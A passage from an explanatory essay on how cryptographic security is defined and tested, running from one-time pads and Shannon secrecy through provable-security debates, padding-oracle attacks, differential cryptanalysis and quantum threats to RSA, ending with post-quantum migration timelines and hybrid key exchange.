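| Message | M (12) | A (0) | R (17) | C (2) | H (7) |
| Key | Q (16) | X (23) | F (5) | T (19) | J (9) |
| Ciphertext | C (2) | X (23) | W (22) | V (21) | Q (16) |

The receiver subtracts the key from CXWVQ and recovers MARCH. An attacker without the key can easily try all 26⁵ = 11,881,376 possible keys. The key QXFTJ gives MARCH, but ZTLVS gives DELAY and NTWTM gives PEACE. Every five-letter string appears exactly once in the results, so the attacker could have written the same list without seeing the ciphertext, and nothing in the ciphertext shows which string is correct. By contrast, a search for a DES key succeeds because the wrong keys produce gibberish or fail to match a known plaintext.

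Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy makes this exact. Let P(*M*) be the probability the attacker gives to message *M* before seeing the ciphertext *C*, and P(*M*|*C*) the probability afterwards. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message and every ciphertext that can occur,

P(*M*|*C*) = P(*M*)

For the five-letter pad, this follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

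P(*M*|*C*) = P(*C*|*M*) × P(*M*) ÷ P(*C*)

For each message, exactly one key produces CXWVQ, and the sender picks each key with probability 1/26⁵. So P(*C*|*M*) is 1/26⁵ for every message. P(*C*) is the average of P(*C*|*M*) over all the messages, so it is also 1/26⁵. The two cancel in Bayes' theorem, so P(*M*|*C*) equals P(*M*). An attacker who thought MARCH was 70% likely and DELAY 30% likely will still think so after intercepting the message, however much computing power they have. They do learn that a message was sent and that it had five letters.

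Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* gives a short proof of Shannon's result that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as possible messages. An attacker can take any ciphertext that can occur and decrypt it with every key. Each key gives one message, so if there are fewer keys than possible messages, at least one possible message is missing from the results. The attacker can rule that message out, so its probability falls from above zero to zero, and the cipher doesn't have perfect secrecy.

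To give perfect secrecy to messages of *n* letters in which any string is possible, a cipher therefore needs at least 26ⁿ keys, and a key written in letters must be at least *n* letters long. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a 56-bit DES key could give perfect secrecy to a message of at most 11 letters.

Using a key twice breaks this requirement, because one key's worth of randomness then has to cover two messages. If the sender adds the same key *K* to two messages, an attacker can subtract one ciphertext from the other:

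(*M*₁ + *K*) − (*M*₂ + *K*) = *M*₁ − *M*₂

If a sender encrypts two messages with the same one-time pad page, an attacker can combine the ciphertexts so that the key cancels out. The attacker can then guess a likely word in one message and check whether it produces readable text in the other. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some pad pages twice, which let American and British codebreakers read parts of its messages.

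The pad suits people who can meet in advance and will later exchange a small number of important messages. For most other uses, the keys are too much trouble. Encrypting a gigabyte of data takes a gigabyte of fresh random key, which the sender must deliver securely before using it. If 1,000 people want to write to one another privately, they need a separate pad for each of the 499,500 pairs. Everyone must also guard the pads until they use them and destroy them afterwards.

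The pad also doesn't stop an attacker from altering a message. Someone who correctly guesses that CXWVQ stands for MARCH can subtract MARCH, add DELAY and send on TBQTH, which the receiver will decrypt as DELAY. Senders can add a check against tampering, but this uses more key.

Ordinary encryption gives up perfect secrecy so that a short key can protect a large amount of data. If a gigabyte of text is encrypted with a 128-bit key, almost every wrong key produces gibberish, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and recognize the right one. Reyzin concludes that any scheme more efficient than the one-time pad has to assume the attacker's computing power is limited.

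## Defining security against every attacker within stated limits

A long key defeats brute-force search, but an attacker may find a faster method that exploits the cipher's design. Until the early 1980s, designers mostly tested new ciphers against the attacks they knew and hoped there were no others. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali instead defined a cipher as secure only if no attacker within a stated limit on computation could learn anything about a message by any method.

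### Hiding every fact about a message

Public-key encryption then relied on trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. In RSA, the best-known scheme, the sender treats the message as a number, raises it to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two large primes. The receiver can reverse the calculation by using the primes. Nobody has published an efficient way to reverse it without them on an ordinary computer.

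*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) compares a hard-to-reverse function to a handkerchief over someone's face. Strangers won't recognise the person, but the person's mother will, and anybody can see their height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse for random numbers might be easy to reverse for English sentences. It might also hide the message as a whole while revealing every second bit.

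They wanted people to be able to play poker by telephone, a game that is ruined if a player can work out the suit of a hidden card. Richard Lipton had already found that an earlier scheme by the inventors of RSA leaked one bit of information about the hidden cards.

Goldwasser and Micali's requirement, now called semantic security, is that anything an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, they could also have computed without the ciphertext. The 1982 paper applied this to yes-or-no facts that are easy to compute from the message. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) extended it to every fact about the message. If 70% of a company's telegrams are orders to buy, an attacker can guess "buy" every time and be right 70% of the time. Intercepting the ciphertext must not noticeably raise that success rate. Semantic security relaxes Shannon's perfect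 secrecy to cover only attackers with limited computing power.

### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security is awkward to check directly, because there are endlessly many facts about a message that might leak. The 1984 paper therefore gave another definition and proved that any scheme that meets it is also semantically secure. Cryptographers now usually present it as a game between an attacker and a referee:

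1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. The referee secretly tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker computes for as long as the limit allows and guesses which message it was.

The attacker's advantage measures how much better they do than a coin toss:

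advantage = |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|

The absolute value bars make the result positive, because an attacker who is usually wrong can win by reversing every guess. The two messages have equal length because encryption doesn't normally hide length. The attacker chooses the messages, so the designer doesn't have to predict what people will send. The definition therefore covers the worst attacker and the worst pair of messages that attacker can find. But it averages over keys, because any attacker might guess a particular key by luck.

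Even a small advantage over random guessing can be dangerous. Suppose an attacker guesses an encrypted bit correctly 51% of the time. If the sender encrypts the same bit 10,000 times and the attacker's errors are independent, a majority vote of the guesses will be right about 98% of the time. Goldwasser and Micali required the advantage to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the key length *k* grows, for every attacker whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of *k*.

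An attacker can win this game against any public-key scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. Suppose a clinic encrypts each test result, POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, with a doctor's public key. An attacker encrypts both words with the same key and sees which result matches the clinic's ciphertext. The guess is always correct, so the advantage is 1/2, the largest possible, even if nobody can reverse the function. In the version of the game for shared keys, the attacker can ask the referee to encrypt chosen messages and win by making the same comparison.

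Goldwasser and Micali's solution was to make encryption random. The receiver publishes *n*, a product of two secret primes, and a number *y* that is not a square modulo either prime (no whole number squared leaves the same remainder as *y* when divided by that prime). For each bit, the sender picks a random *x*. To send 0, they compute *x*² and keep the remainder after dividing by *n*. To send 1, they do the same with *yx*². With primes 7 and 11, so that *n* = 77, and *y* = 6, three choices of *x* give:

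| Random *x* | Ciphertext for 0 | Ciphertext for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 23 | 61 |

The receiver divides the ciphertext by 7. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4 means 0, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 means 1. Anyone can factor 77, but if *n* has hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without the primes. The scheme is wasteful because each bit of the message becomes a number as long as *n*. With a 2,048-bit *n*, a one-kilobyte message takes up two megabytes.

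### Turning an attacker into a solver

Cryptographers cannot test a scheme against every possible attacker, so they use a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attacker into a solver for a problem they believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no successful attacker exists.

Michael Rabin gave a simple example for a variant of RSA that encrypts a message by squaring it modulo *n*. Suppose an attacker has a machine that finds square roots modulo 77. The attacker picks 10 at random, squares it to get 100, and gives the machine 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Modulo 77, 23 has four square roots, 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the machine's input doesn't show which one the attacker picked. If the machine returns 45, then 45 − 10 = 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a factor of *n*. The answer 32 gives the factor 11 in the same way, while 10 and 67 give no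 factor. Each attempt therefore has an even chance of success, so anyone who can find square roots can soon factor *n*.

Goldwasser and Micali found a gap in this guarantee. The reduction uses squares of random numbers, whose square roots are almost never English sentences. A machine that could decrypt only English sentences would therefore be useless for factoring, even though it could decrypt mail written in English.

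Their own reduction has no such gap. The problem they assumed to be hard is deciding whether a number *z* is a square modulo *n*. For one-bit messages, *z* is itself a valid ciphertext, so an attacker who can distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 can also decide whether *z* is a square.

Longer messages need another step. Suppose the attacker's program outputs "1" for 60% of the encryptions of one message and 50% of the encryptions of another, and the messages differ in 1,000 bits. If the first message is changed into the second one bit at a time, the 10-point drop is spread over 1,000 changes, so at least one change accounts for 0.01 percentage points or more. The solver finds that change by sampling, puts *z* in place of the bit that changes and encrypts the other bits normally. The program's output now gives weak evidence about whether *z* is a square. Multiplying *z* by a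 random square doesn't affect whether it is a square, so the solver can repeat the test with fresh random squares until the combined evidence is reliable.

Results about what happens as keys grow don't tell an engineer what key length to use. The concrete form of the definition therefore fixes a time limit *t* and a bound ε on success. A scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if every attacker who runs for at most time *t* satisfies

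|Pr[correct guess] − 1/2| ≤ ε

Brute-force search shows what the numbers mean. An attacker who finds the key with probability *p*, and otherwise guesses, is right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, which gives an advantage of *p*/2. In one hour, the EFF's 1998 machine could try 0.44% of all 56-bit keys, for an advantage of 0.0022. Against a 128-bit key, the same hour's work would give an advantage of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. No scheme with a 56-bit key can therefore promise an ε below 0.0022 for that much computing, and a reduction is needed to show that no cleverer attacker does better. (Guarantees for machine-learning models usually cover a much narrower class of attacks, such as small changes to an image.)

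### Attackers who can ask for decryptions

Goldwasser and Micali assumed a passive attacker, who knows the encryption method and eavesdrops. A real attacker can also send messages to the receiver and watch what happens. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* traces how cryptographers extended the definitions to cover this. From 1990, they considered an attacker who can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted before seeing the challenge, which is the ciphertext they have to break. From 1991, they also considered an adaptive attacker, who can continue after seeing the challenge and choose each new ciphertext based on earlier answers. This attacker can request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge.

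The 1984 scheme fails against this stronger attacker. Suppose the challenge is 24, which stands for 1 in the example above. The attacker multiplies it by the square 4 to get 96, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 77. Since 19 is different from the challenge, the referee decrypts it, and the answer is again 1.

Once definitions could vary the attacker's powers separately from the goal, cryptographers needed to know which definitions implied which. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compared two goals, privacy and non-malleability, each against three types of attacker. Non-malleability rules out changes like the step from 24 to 19, in which an attacker turns a ciphertext into another whose message is related to the original.

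In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that these definitions mattered in practice when he published an attack on SSL, the protocol that protected purchases on the web. The definitions had been easy to see as excessive, because no sensible server decrypts messages for strangers and tells them the result. According to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, a paper from 2000, cryptographers had generally regarded active attackers as a theoretical concern. A browser using SSL chose a secret, added padding in a fixed format, encrypted the result with the server's RSA key and sent it. Many servers returned an error if the decrypted message had the wrong format.

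An attacker who had recorded a connection could later send the server altered versions of its ciphertext and note which ones produced a format error. Each version that passed narrowed the range in which the secret could lie. Fewer than one random number in 30,000 has the right format, so the attack took between several hundred thousand and about a million messages, which was practical against a busy server. The attacker learned only whether each version had the right format. A scheme secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks would have withstood this, because the definition of that security allows the attacker full decryptions, which are enough to work out whether each format is correct.

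Cramer and Shoup (1998) published an encryption scheme with a proof of security against adaptive attackers, and knew of no earlier scheme that was both practical and provably secure in this sense. The web didn't switch to it. The maintainers of the RSA encryption standard added a stronger padding method called OAEP, but SSL and its successor TLS kept the old padding, so developers had to make servers behave identically whether or not the padding was correctly formatted.

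In December 2017, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young reported that slight variations of the attack still worked on sites under 27 of the 100 most popular web domains. To prove it, they used the attack to sign a message with Facebook's private key, which was possible because RSA uses the same calculation for signing and decrypting. Some servers no longer sent a distinctive error message but revealed the same information by dropping the connection or by waiting. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed RSA encryption, as *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) notes. The flaw had lasted at least 19 years because the earlier repair depended on every developer hiding every difference in how servers responded, and many failed to do so.

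### An attacker who controls the network

A secure encryption scheme can still be part of an insecure protocol. In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker for studying whole protocols. This attacker carries all the messages on the network and can read, block, alter, repeat or invent them. The attacker is also a registered user with their own keys, so other users may willingly start a conversation with them. Their only limit is that they can't break the encryption, which Dolev and Yao assumed could be undone only with the right key.

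The relay attack that Lowe found in 1995 on Needham and Schroeder's protocol requires exactly this attacker. In the protocol, Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with his public key. Bob sends back her number and a fresh one of his own, both encrypted with her public key. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted with his public key. Each has apparently shown that they can decrypt messages meant for them.

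But Bob's reply doesn't include his name, so Alice can't tell who wrote it. If she has opened a conversation with Mallory, a dishonest user, Mallory can re-encrypt her first message for Bob and send it to him. Mallory can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who sends the number inside back to Mallory, encrypted with his key. He can now complete the exchange with Bob in her name.

A model that assumed all registered users were honest would have excluded the attack. Dolev and Yao's model allowed it, but nobody noticed it for another twelve years. A sufficiently strong threat model only helps if someone thoroughly searches the attacks it allows. The sealed-box assumption makes that search easier because it gives the attacker a fixed set of moves, and in 1996 Lowe showed that a computer program could find his attack automatically. But the same assumption hides other attacks. Multiplying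 24 by 4 turned a real ciphertext into another with the same contents, which nobody can do with a sealed box.

### Where the proofs stop

A side channel is information that a device reveals through its behaviour, such as how long a calculation takes or how much electricity it uses. OAEP, the padding introduced after Bleichenbacher's attack, had a security proof. In 2001, James Manger showed that an attacker could still recover messages if the server's errors or response times revealed at which stage decryption had failed. His attack needed little more than a thousand messages for a 1,024-bit key.

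In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) describe a longer series of proofs and attacks in TLS. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's method of combining encryption with a tamper check was secure in a simplified model that left out padding. Two years later, Brice Canvel and three colleagues recovered plaintext by distinguishing padding errors from failed tamper checks. In 2006, TLS 1.1 reduced the timing difference between the two kinds of error but didn't remove it, because its designers thought the remainder was too small to exploit. In 2011, Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the revised method secure as long as decryption didn't reveal why it had failed. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson used the remaining timing difference to attack it.

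These proofs were mathematically correct. The successful attackers stayed within the computing power the models allowed but could observe something the models left out. Side channels are hard to model because what leaks depends on the chip, the software and how close the attacker can get. Some theorems guarantee security if, for example, no more than half the bits of a key leak, but Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could be sure of that in practice. Fixing one side channel can also open another. Programmers sometimes add dummy steps so that a device takes the same time for every key bit. An attacker who can cause a fault during a step can then tell which steps are dummies, because faults in those don't change the result.

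A proof can also describe a slightly different protocol from the one in use. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for a way of pairing Bluetooth devices. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and their owner compares a six-digit code on both devices to check that nobody has tampered with the points. Lindell's proof assumed that the code depended on both coordinates, but real devices used only one. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could alter the other coordinate and, in a quarter of attempts, make the two devices agree on a key the attacker knew.

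Even a correct proof may guarantee very little if its reduction is loose, meaning that the solver needs far more work than the attacker. In the example with 1,000-bit messages, the solver had to amplify a difference of 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001, which takes roughly 1/0.0001², or 100 million, runs of the attacker's program. If a problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve and the reduction runs the attacker 2⁴⁰ times, the proof rules out only attackers who need fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. A machine performing 88 billion steps per second would finish that many in about 12 seconds. Such a fast attack may not exist, but the proof provides no evidence against one unless the designer compensates with larger keys.

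A similar loss can occur when a system has many users. Most classic definitions consider one user at a time. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance against each user and can attack a million users with little more effort than attacking one, they can expect about one success.

All these reductions also assume that some problem is hard, and nobody has proved this for the problems used in public-key encryption. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged this in 1984, and relied on problems such as factoring because mathematicians had tried for centuries to solve them. Newer assumptions have been studied for much less time. Koblitz and Menezes describe an encryption scheme whose designers claimed at least 80 bits of security for two sets of parameters, but other researchers recovered the private keys in 5 and 30 minutes. Cramer and Shoup's scheme uses a more established assumption, but Shoup points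 out in *Using Hash Functions as a Hedge against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* that its basic version is insecure if that assumption is false.

### The dispute over provable security

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which appeared online in 2006, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, repeated the criticism in a journal for mathematicians in 2007. Several cryptographers wrote to the journal's editors in protest, and a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2007) accused him of belittling an entire field.

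Koblitz and Menezes think proofs are worth keeping because they rule out whole classes of attack and force designers to be precise, and because failing to complete one sometimes exposes a weakness. They object mainly to the word "proof" and would prefer "argument", because "proof" may lead engineers to think that a protocol is certainly secure and discourage others from examining it.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) defended rigorous analysis by arguing that attackers act after the design is finished and usually do something the designer didn't expect. Informal security arguments depend on the designer's intuition rather than the attacker's, which is what matters. He concluded that designers can justify assumptions about an attacker's computing ability but not about the attacker's strategy.

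He also argued that, although every proof needs an assumption, a simple assumption is better than assuming that the whole system is secure, because it is easier to judge. His example was the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs seem impossible for hard problems, but researchers showed that they exist if some calculations are easy to perform and hard to reverse, which most people find believable.

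Goldreich's case against guessing the attacker's strategy is persuasive, and Bleichenbacher's attack supports it. But the TLS attacks show that designers have to make assumptions about what the attacker can observe as well as what it can compute, because every definition fixes both. Koblitz and Menezes are right that these definitions have repeatedly left out things that real attackers could see. However, their evidence is a collection of failures, so it doesn't show how often proofs held up or whether protocols without proofs did any better. The 2011 TLS proof was also useful because it explicitly stated the condition that the 2013 attack violated, and they give it little credit for this.

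The disagreement has practical consequences when a proof seems to make a precaution unnecessary. Krawczyk designed a faster version of MQV, a key-exchange protocol, and left out its check on the other party's public key because his proof didn't appear to need it. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. The proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack. Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping such checks as a safety margin. Goldreich was mainly defending a method of research, and he agreed that applying its results takes judgement.

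The standard definition of security for digital signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody be able to forge a signature. It doesn't rule out an attacker creating a new key under which another person's existing signature also appears to be the attacker's. In 2015, researchers found that this could have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website through a draft protocol of the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt. The developers fixed the protocol before putting it into use. Koblitz and Menezes note that requiring signers to include their public key in the message would have prevented the standard attacks of this kind, although the definition gave no reason to do so.

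## Allowing for attacks and machines that do not exist yet

Someone may know of an attack for years before anyone publishes it. The best-documented case concerns DES, which was designed at IBM. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team already knew by 1974 of a powerful attack that other cryptographers began to publish only around 1990. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, so after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret to protect an American advantage over other countries.

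### Differential cryptanalysis

The attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, compares the encryptions of two messages. DES puts each message through 16 similar rounds. Every round mixes in key bits by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every step. If the attacker instead follows the difference between two messages *m* and *m*′, the key bits *k* cancel:

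(*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*′ ⊕ *k*) = *m* ⊕ *m*′

A one-time pad page used twice fails for the same reason. DES also has eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. They make the difference harder to follow but don't hide it completely. The 64 possible inputs to the first S-box form 32 pairs whose members differ by 110100. If the table spread its results evenly, each of the 16 possible output differences would occur for two pairs. Only eight occur, and one, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who predicts it will be right a quarter of the time.

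The attacker combines such predictions into a pattern that covers most of the rounds, then has many message pairs encrypted. When two ciphertexts differ as predicted, the attacker assumes that the pattern held throughout and works backward to find the key bits.

IBM's rules allowed no output difference to occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and they forced most patterns to pass through many S-boxes. The best pattern that remained uses three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. It survives each of those rounds with probability

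7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8,192 ≈ 1/234

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the attack, needed the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, six of which use the S-boxes. That takes about 234⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages. This is fewer than the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys in a brute-force search, but Coppersmith considered the comparison misleading. An attacker can search for keys on their own machines, whereas the chosen messages have to be encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. At a million messages per second, that machine would need about five years.

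Coppersmith had helped design the S-boxes and wanted to end rumours of a hidden trapdoor, so he was not a neutral source. But anyone can check the published tables against the design rules he gave, and researchers had already worked out several of those rules from the tables alone. His account is good evidence that IBM and the NSA were about 16 years ahead of the public in this technique. We can't tell from it how common such leads are, because outsiders can't count the techniques that are still secret.

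The IBM team missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It looks for simple equations that hold slightly more or less often than they would by chance. It needs less text than Biham and Shamir's attack, and the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. IBM had a rule against such equations for single output bits of an S-box but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, none for combinations of output bits. The partial rule helped, and he still thought a key search was easier than Matsui's attack. He recommended larger S-boxes and more rounds for future ciphers.

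### Competitions and spare rounds

Extra rounds can weaken an attack the designer doesn't know about. An attack using the pattern above would need 234 times as many messages for every two rounds added to DES. A protection's security margin is the distance between the best known attack and the point at which the protection fails.

A designer can't judge this distance alone. Bruce Schneier observed that anyone can create an algorithm they can't break themselves, which is now known as Schneier's law. Designers fix every weakness they find, so any that remain are ones they missed, and their failure to break the design mostly reflects the limits of their own skill.

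NIST chose DES's successor in an open competition that began in 1997. Fifteen teams submitted ciphers, and each had a reason to look for flaws in the others. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, won and became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Ross Anderson, Biham and Lars Knudsen designed the runner-up, Serpent. They thought 16 rounds were enough to resist known attacks but used 32, which made their cipher slower.

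AES has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left. For the 10-round version, the best attacks that are much faster than brute force reach seven rounds. A 2011 method covers all ten but is only about four times faster than brute force. Even the seven-round attack is impractical. According to Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. At a trillion messages per second, that would take about 1.3 trillion years.

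Green thinks public-key encryption is more vulnerable to new attacks than ordinary ciphers are. The designer of an ordinary cipher can combine messy operations until nobody can untangle them, but a public-key scheme needs a trapdoor function, which must rest on a neat mathematical structure. Researchers have found only a few such structures, and Green doubts that enough people have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks.

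### The quantum attacker

Researchers have already found a fast attack on the most widely used public-key schemes, but the machine it needs doesn't exist yet. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor the number *n* in an RSA key. His method looks for a repeating cycle. With *n* = 77, for instance, the powers of 12 leave these remainders:

12, 67, 34, 23, 45, 1, 12, 67, …

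The cycle has length 6. The number halfway through is 34, and 34² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so 34² − 1 = 33 × 35 is a multiple of 77. Neither 33 nor 35 is a multiple of 77, so each must share one prime factor with 77. The greatest common divisor of 33 and 77 is 11, and that of 35 and 77 is 7. If a starting number doesn't work, the attacker tries another.

An RSA-2048 key, a common size, has 617 digits, and its cycles are far too long for any ordinary computer to find this way. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. This lets it work on a combination of many powers and use interference, like that between overlapping waves, to find the length of the cycle. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which has shorter keys than RSA and protects much of the web's traffic.

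Longer RSA keys give little protection against Shor's algorithm. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) that going from a 2,048-bit key to a 4,096-bit one raises the number of error-corrected qubits needed from 1,399 to 2,692 and the number of basic operations about sixfold. By contrast, adding three bits to a key multiplies the work of a brute-force search by eight.

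Ordinary ciphers such as AES face a weaker threat from quantum computers. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches 2ⁿ keys in about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which reduces a 128-bit key to about 2⁶⁴ steps. The steps have to run one after another, so if each took a microsecond, the search would last about 580,000 years. A million quantum computers would speed it up only a thousandfold, to about 580 years, because Grover's advantage shrinks as each machine searches fewer keys. A microsecond is also optimistic for the attacker, since each step has to run the whole cipher. Designers who want more margin can use a 256-bit key, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to find.

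### How large a machine RSA would take

Physical qubits are error-prone, so a quantum computer would combine many of them into each reliable logical qubit. Estimates of how many physical qubits are needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 1 billion | |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours, on a flat grid where each qubit connects to its neighbours |
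| 2025 | Under 1 million | Similar hardware |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month, with many long-range connections |

The 2010 figure appears in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). The 2019 estimate comes from Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, and Gidney cut it twentyfold in 2025. Part of that saving came from using fewer logical qubits and a longer computation. The 2019 design needed about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.6 billion operations, while the 2025 design needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion operations. More efficient error correction accounts for most of the rest.

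From 2010 to 2025 the requirement fell about a thousandfold, halving every 18 months on average. Blaze and colleagues expected ordinary computing to get cheaper at the same rate, but this fall came from better algorithms and error correction, worked out before anyone had a machine to run them on.

The 2026 figure comes from *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), which makes bolder assumptions and uses newer error-correcting codes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that the design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that its codes have not been extensively simulated and lack efficient decoders. According to that paper, a simpler machine with half a million qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys and would be more feasible to build. Another 2026 estimate, from Caltech and listed in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI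 Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), is as low as 10,000 qubits made from movable atoms.

Today's quantum computers have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), and are too noisy to run Shor's algorithm on a real key. The largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15, the internet company Cloudflare says in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that security agencies think practical machines are years or even decades away.

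Cloudflare warns against using factoring records to judge progress. Even on conservative estimates, it expects quantum computers to be able to break RSA-2048 less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring. If so, an organization that waits for a public demonstration will have too little time to replace its systems. The falling estimates of how large a quantum computer is needed don't give a date either, because they leave open whether engineers can build one.

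### When to start the replacement

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years an organization needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker has the machine. The data is safe only if

*x* + *y* ≤ *z*

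The two times are added together because the organization keeps sending vulnerable messages until the change is complete, and the last of them must stay secret for another *x* years.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 25 years, and changing its systems takes seven. The old encryption then has to hold for 32 years. If a machine that can break it arrives in 15, the last records sent under the old system will be exposed 17 years too early, and the hospital should have started 17 years ago. A shop that also needs seven years to change its systems, but whose order data matters for only three, needs the old encryption to hold for 10 years, so it could wait another five before starting. Nobody knows when the machine will arrive, but some of the hospital's records would be exposed too early even if it were 30 years away.

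For digital signatures, *x* hardly matters, because a future quantum computer can't affect a signature check that someone made years earlier. The old signatures only have to be out of use before the machine exists, but that can still take decades. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warned in December 2026 that devices may be unable to change the algorithm that checks their firmware (built-in software) for as long as they remain in use. If a company sells such a device today and customers use it for 20 years, someone with a quantum computer in 2040 could forge an update for it.

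In 2024, NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which ordinary computers can run and quantum computers should be unable to break. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs messages. Both depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A third standard, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions instead.

US federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The target for the remaining systems is 2035. Britain recommends that organizations finish planning by 2028, move their high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the migration by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum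 transition on track*.

Mosca's test shows how much these dates depend on attackers getting the machine late. If an agency sends a document under the old encryption in early 2035 and needs it to stay secret for 20 years, the document is safe only if no attacker has the machine before 2055. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and in December 2026 it told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately.

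Web traffic has moved to post-quantum encryption much faster than most government systems. In October 2025, this encryption protected just over half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare. By December 2026 the share was 73%, according to a Cloudflare figure in Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. A few browser makers and network companies can switch a large part of the web with software updates, an option that owners of old hardware don't have.

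### SIKE and hybrid encryption

A scheme designed to resist quantum computers may still fail against ordinary ones. SIKE was a post-quantum candidate in NIST's selection process that exchanged keys using secret maps between elliptic curves. Its underlying method dated from 2011, and its small keys made it attractive. In the summer of 2022, after SIKE had reached the fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven recovered its keys in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

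Their attack used extra information that the scheme published along with each key, and a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The theorem was available when SIKE's designers began, but nobody had connected it with this kind of encryption. Assuming an attacker with more computing power wouldn't have revealed the problem, and modestly larger keys wouldn't have solved it.

Hybrid encryption limits the damage from such a surprise. Two computers agree on one secret, *K*₁, by an established method such as elliptic curves, and on another, *K*₂, by a post-quantum one. They then compute the key they will actually use from both:

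*K* = hash(*K*₁, *K*₂)

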